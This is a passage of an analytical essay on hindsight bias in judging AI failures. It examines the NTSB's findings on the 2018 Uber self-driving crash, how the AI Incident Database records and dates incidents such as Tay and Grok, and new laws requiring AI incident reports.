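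The evidence about Volvo's brakes calls for more caution. The car came with an automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians, and Uber had set it to switch off whenever its own software was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation replayed a known scenario with ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The system's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. An independent track test with a dummy gave results similar to Volvo's, but the NTSB concluded only that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

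Volvo's automatic braking would have helped that night, but that doesn't settle whether Uber was wrong to disable it. Uber and Volvo had technical reasons: the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to choose between conflicting brake commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash, but it is unclear how much delay solving them in 2017 would have caused. The stronger criticism is that Uber removed one safeguard without fully replacing it. Uber knew the limits on its own system's braking before the crash because it had set them.

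Hindsight may have influenced the NTSB most in its treatment of drug testing. Uber's rules required tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor but still cited the missing tests as a sign of an "inadequate safety culture". A company that ignores one safety rule may well ignore others. But without the same records from other test fleets, the missing tests can't show that Uber was unusually careless.

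### "Predictable and avoidable"

The strongest claim about foresight in the published report comes from a concurring statement that Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg added six days after the board adopted its findings. He wrote that this was no accident but a crash that was "predictable and avoidable", and that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". The board was more restrained in the main text, writing that Uber should have anticipated jaywalkers and system failures in general, and managed the risk.

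Landsberg supported the claim with an NTSB study of pedestrian safety, which he said made the potential for a pedestrian death "highly predictable". According to the study, nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70% happen between intersections. But the NTSB published it in September 2018, six months after Herzberg died, so nobody at Uber could have read it before the crash.

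The study's data predate the Uber crash, so part of Landsberg's argument holds. The study examined 15 fatal crashes from 2016, and Landsberg's percentages presumably come from national statistics for earlier years. Uber could have learned from such statistics that a pedestrian death was most likely to happen at night and away from a crosswalk. But the percentages describe only pedestrians who died, so they don't measure how likely a test car was to kill one. Uber's phone violations and its operators' encounters with jaywalkers are much better evidence for Landsberg's conclusion than the study he chose.

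Smith, the law professor, told Wired that the industry's view had shifted the same way. Before the crash, people at other companies thought such a crash could happen to anybody, and afterwards they thought, "Well, yeah, of course, it was Uber." That sounds like hindsight bias, but Smith himself had raised concerns before the crash. He had advised California to revoke Uber's test registrations, and when Arizona welcomed the company he warned that "there are risks to that level of permissiveness".

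### Was the operator the cause?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

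In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, an expert witness on human factors, finds it astonishing that the NTSB named Vasquez, and not Uber, as the probable cause of the crash. The NTSB had explained at length that people are very poor at watching reliable automation and that Uber had put Vasquez in that position. Green suspects that investigators pick whoever had the last chance to prevent a crash, because it is easy to imagine afterwards that person acting differently. He would rather ask why looking away seemed safe to Vasquez at the time. His answer is that she had driven the route 72 times without trouble.

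Green quotes the passage "Why would someone do this? … Automation complacency!" as the report's own and takes the exclamation mark as a sign of how strongly the NTSB believed it, but Landsberg wrote those words in his separate statement. Green's objection still applies to the report, because the main text also calls Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

Complacency can explain why an operator's attention drifts, but it is a weaker explanation for Vasquez streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. According to Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, Vasquez said she was only listening to it while she checked work messages on another phone. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, including one 26.5-second glance that it described as deliberate. One can see this as a serious lapse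 without knowing about Herzberg's death. Uber had already fired nine operators for using their phones, including one who, Wired reports, had taken a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car.

The criticism of Vasquez doesn't depend on hindsight, but the NTSB's ranking of causes is harder to defend. Vasquez broke a rule on a route that had always been safe for her, while Uber knew that other operators were breaking the same rule and had removed the person most likely to stop them. Green also complains that the NTSB left the software off its list of causes. Templeton defends that choice by arguing that every test car has faults that could cause a crash if the operator isn't watching, so blaming the faults would mean blaming road testing itself. This is a good reason to leave out the software, but it makes Uber's supervision of its operators even more important.

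The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame. Its rules describe its investigations as fact-finding, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. "Probable cause" is therefore a technical term, not a verdict, but Green replies that most readers will still take it as a verdict.

In the criminal case, prosecutors did assign blame, but only to Vasquez. About a year after the crash, a prosecutor announced that Arizona would not charge Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter. The state prosecuted Vasquez, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

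## How does the AI Incident Database record failures, and does that guard against hindsight?

No agency like the NTSB investigated Tay or Sydney. For most AI failures, the public has to rely on press coverage. The AI Incident Database, a free online archive, is one of the largest collections of that coverage. The machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he started the project in late 2018. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies, launched it publicly in November 2020.

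In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), McGregor argued that companies keep making the same mistakes with AI because nobody keeps a shared record of them. His model was commercial aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry archives and analyses its accidents. In *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog, the organisers wrote that the database was ready to ensure that failures of imagination "can only happen once".

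The archive has grown quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists entries numbered up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026, including 148 that editors added since the start of May.

### Inside an entry

The AI Incident Database's editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how to apply this definition. A harm counts only if it probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. An offensive reply from a chatbot doesn't qualify on its own, so editors look for a consequence such as psychological injury.

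The database records risks that haven't yet led to an event separately, as issues. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explained that such cases had piled up in the review queue because the definition of an incident required an event. Issues are the closest thing the database has to a pre-event record. Deepa Gupta's forum complaint about Sydney would probably have counted as an issue if somebody had submitted it before the launch.

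In the AI Incident Database, a report is one published account of an incident, and editors attach as many as they find useful. The entry for Tay (*Incident 6*) has 28 reports, and the entry for the Uber crash (*Incident 4*) has 25. McGregor wanted several reports per incident because people often disagree about what went wrong. Editors record when each report came out and keep its wording.

Dating the incident can be harder. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended. Editors prefer the date of the harmful event or of the first known harm. If they can't establish either, they use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report. Even Tay's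 date is inconsistent. The entry gives March 24, 2016, but a classification on the same page gives March 23, and one of the attached news stories also dates Tay's failure to the 23rd.

Editors don't rule on who or what caused a harm, and they use words such as "allegedly" in titles when the facts are in dispute. Atherton and McGregor tell them to state an event directly once the company has admitted it, but the titles don't always follow this rule. The current title on the AI Incident Database's *Taybot* page uses "Allegedly Posts" for Tay's racist content, although Microsoft apologised for the tweets within days. The Uber title is "Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona". Readers therefore can't rely on "allegedly" as a sign of doubt.

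Outside groups later add opinions about cause by applying classification schemes to the entries. Paeth and colleagues describe one in which annotators must mark each technical cause as "known" or only "potential" and give their reasons. Another scheme sorts failures into three types, but its annotators assigned all three to Tay, so the result doesn't narrow down the type of failure. Annotators using the same scheme, as set out on the AI Incident Database site, labelled 4 of 100 incidents "deliberate or expected", but hindsight distorts judgments about whether a failure was expected.

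Both entries also carry a machine-made classification, using a scheme from MIT, that lists "AI" as the main cause. A reader can therefore conclude that AI was the main cause, even though the editors didn't name one. For the Uber crash, the NTSB had far more evidence and named the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

### Where hindsight gets in

In the October 2026 editing guide, Atherton and McGregor mention hindsight bias and warn editors against treating a later recall or verdict "as though the risk was obvious at the incident date". They advise editors to preserve the chronology and distinguish what people knew at each stage. McGregor's 2021 paper and the 2024 paper by Paeth and colleagues don't mention hindsight bias.

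The AI Incident Database keeps dated reports of an incident side by side, so someone reading them in order can see when each claim became public and is less likely to assume that everyone knew it from the start. The first report in the Uber entry, from Quartz, said the car hit a woman "at a crosswalk". Fortune (2018) reported that she was outside one, and later articles in the entry agree. In May 2018 two outlets reported claims that a software fault had caused the crash. By June the coverage had turned to the television show that Rafaela Vasquez was streaming, and in 2019 The Register reported that the software wasn't designed to detect jaywalkers.

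But this is a record of what people learned after the crash, and judging foreseeability requires evidence of what they knew before it. The database contains little such evidence. All 28 reports on Tay date from after its launch, and they don't include Fortune's launch-day article about Tay and XiaoIce or the warnings that Miller and colleagues published in 2008 and 2011. Editors preserve each article's wording, including any hindsight in it. That is the right policy for an archive, but it means that all 28 reports may share the same bias.

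The NTSB had much better evidence than the database's editors, who have no access to the car's data or to Uber's internal records. In November 2019 it released more than 400 pages of reports and documents on the Uber crash, according to *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019). The editors' guide ranks official investigations among the best sources, yet none of the 25 reports in the Uber entry comes from the NTSB. Six of the headlines are about what Vasquez was watching, and none is about the NTSB's final report.

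The Uber crash is one of the better-documented entries. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites a study that identified 24 sources of risk from public accounts of the crash, and notes that this was possible because investigators had published so much detail. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

### Failures without a denominator

A larger problem is that the database collects only failures, near failures and warnings. XiaoIce's quiet first two years could not have become an entry. In the invented example of 20 chatbot launches, the database would include the one scandal but not the other 19 launches. The website makes this worse by suggesting similar incidents at the bottom of each entry. A reader of the Uber crash entry sees Tesla crashes, a Waymo car colliding with a bus and Uber cars running red lights, and may conclude that the Uber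 crash was inevitable.

Atherton and McGregor write that the database is not "a comprehensive denominator for risk rates" and ask researchers not to use incident counts to compare safety. The database can therefore help researchers find out whether a similar system had failed before, but not how often similar systems ran without trouble.

The failures in the database aren't a representative sample either. Richards and colleagues studied all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it held in March 2025, and warned that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. The press prefers surprising or controversial failures, and almost all the reports are in English. The database also depends heavily on a few people. Atherton alone is credited there with submitting 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. In 2026 he noticed coverage of faked videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards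 through the local press, which produced a cluster of entries from one small country. He cautioned that such clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research.

McGregor suggested in 2021 that the number of reports on an incident could show how much interest it attracted. Richards and colleagues rejected that measure after talking to a prolific contributor, who stopped looking for articles when further ones added nothing new or when time ran out.

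Companies' own accounts are nearly absent from the AI Incident Database. Its editors try to tag official responses, in which a developer or operator publicly acknowledges an incident. They had tagged 163 reports in 48 incidents, but 97% of those reports didn't meet the database's definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers, or a company's remarks to a journalist. Peter Lee's post about Tay was one of the few that did meet it. This gap matters for hindsight because the company usually knows best what its staff had seen before the failure.

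Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid technical mistakes. They think it is more useful for studying how companies, victims and governments behave after a failure.

### Did Tay's entry help anyone foresee Grok?

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Tay had done the same nine years earlier on the same network, then called Twitter. When Grok made its posts, the AI Incident Database had been public for more than four years, and Tay was one of its oldest entries.

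*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions the previous weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk said afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. *xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic and violent posts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that xAI later apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok mirror posts on X.

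The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146*, the entry for this episode, has 34 reports. Their headlines and opening lines don't mention Tay, and neither do the remarks by Musk quoted there, though some of the articles may mention it later. Only an automatic text comparison links the entry to Tay, and it also links the entry to a failure of Facebook's fact-checking on COVID-19. The editors chose a different precedent, from May 2025, when Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers.

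The editors' choice seems right. Tay showed that a chatbot that takes its cues from people on Twitter may end up praising Hitler, so Grok's kind of failure was foreseeable. But the two bots worked differently, and part of Tay's trouble was a repeat function. The May episode is a much stronger warning because it involved the same product only two months earlier, so a critic can argue without citing Tay that xAI should have foreseen the July posts.

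Grok repeated a kind of failure already in the database, but one repeat doesn't prove that the database is useless. If an engineer reads about Tay and fixes a chatbot before launch, no incident follows and no entry records the success. Judging the database by Grok alone would be the same mistake as judging a safety memo by the one company that had a scandal.

A public record is more useful for deciding who is to blame. A company that releases a chatbot on a social network can no longer credibly claim that nobody had thought of the risk. McGregor went too far in writing in 2021 that once people list and share bad outcomes, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms", since nobody has to read the list.

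### Reports that companies must file

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incident data, but he concedes in his 2026 notes that they haven't done so on the scale he wanted. He blames liability. A frank internal account of a failure helps engineers prevent the next one, but it also gives lawyers material for a lawsuit. Companies therefore have reason not to write the documents that would show what they knew before an incident.

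Some governments now require AI incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give large developers 72 hours and fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). McGregor notes that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that nobody has yet built the systems to collect and distribute such reports at scale.

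An early report would record what a company knew within days of a failure, before lawsuits and investigations shaped its account. If a similar system failed a year later, investigators would have a warning with a date and wouldn't need to rely on anyone's memory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists other uses for incident data, including finding new risks and checking whether safeguards work.

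However, these laws would have made little difference in these three cases. They are aimed at developers of advanced AI models, which excludes Uber's test cars, and rude or racist messages would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents. The most useful warning about Sydney was a customer complaint on a support forum. McGregor calls complaints and bug reports "incident analogues" and says that many companies already collect them, but a company can still leave them unread.
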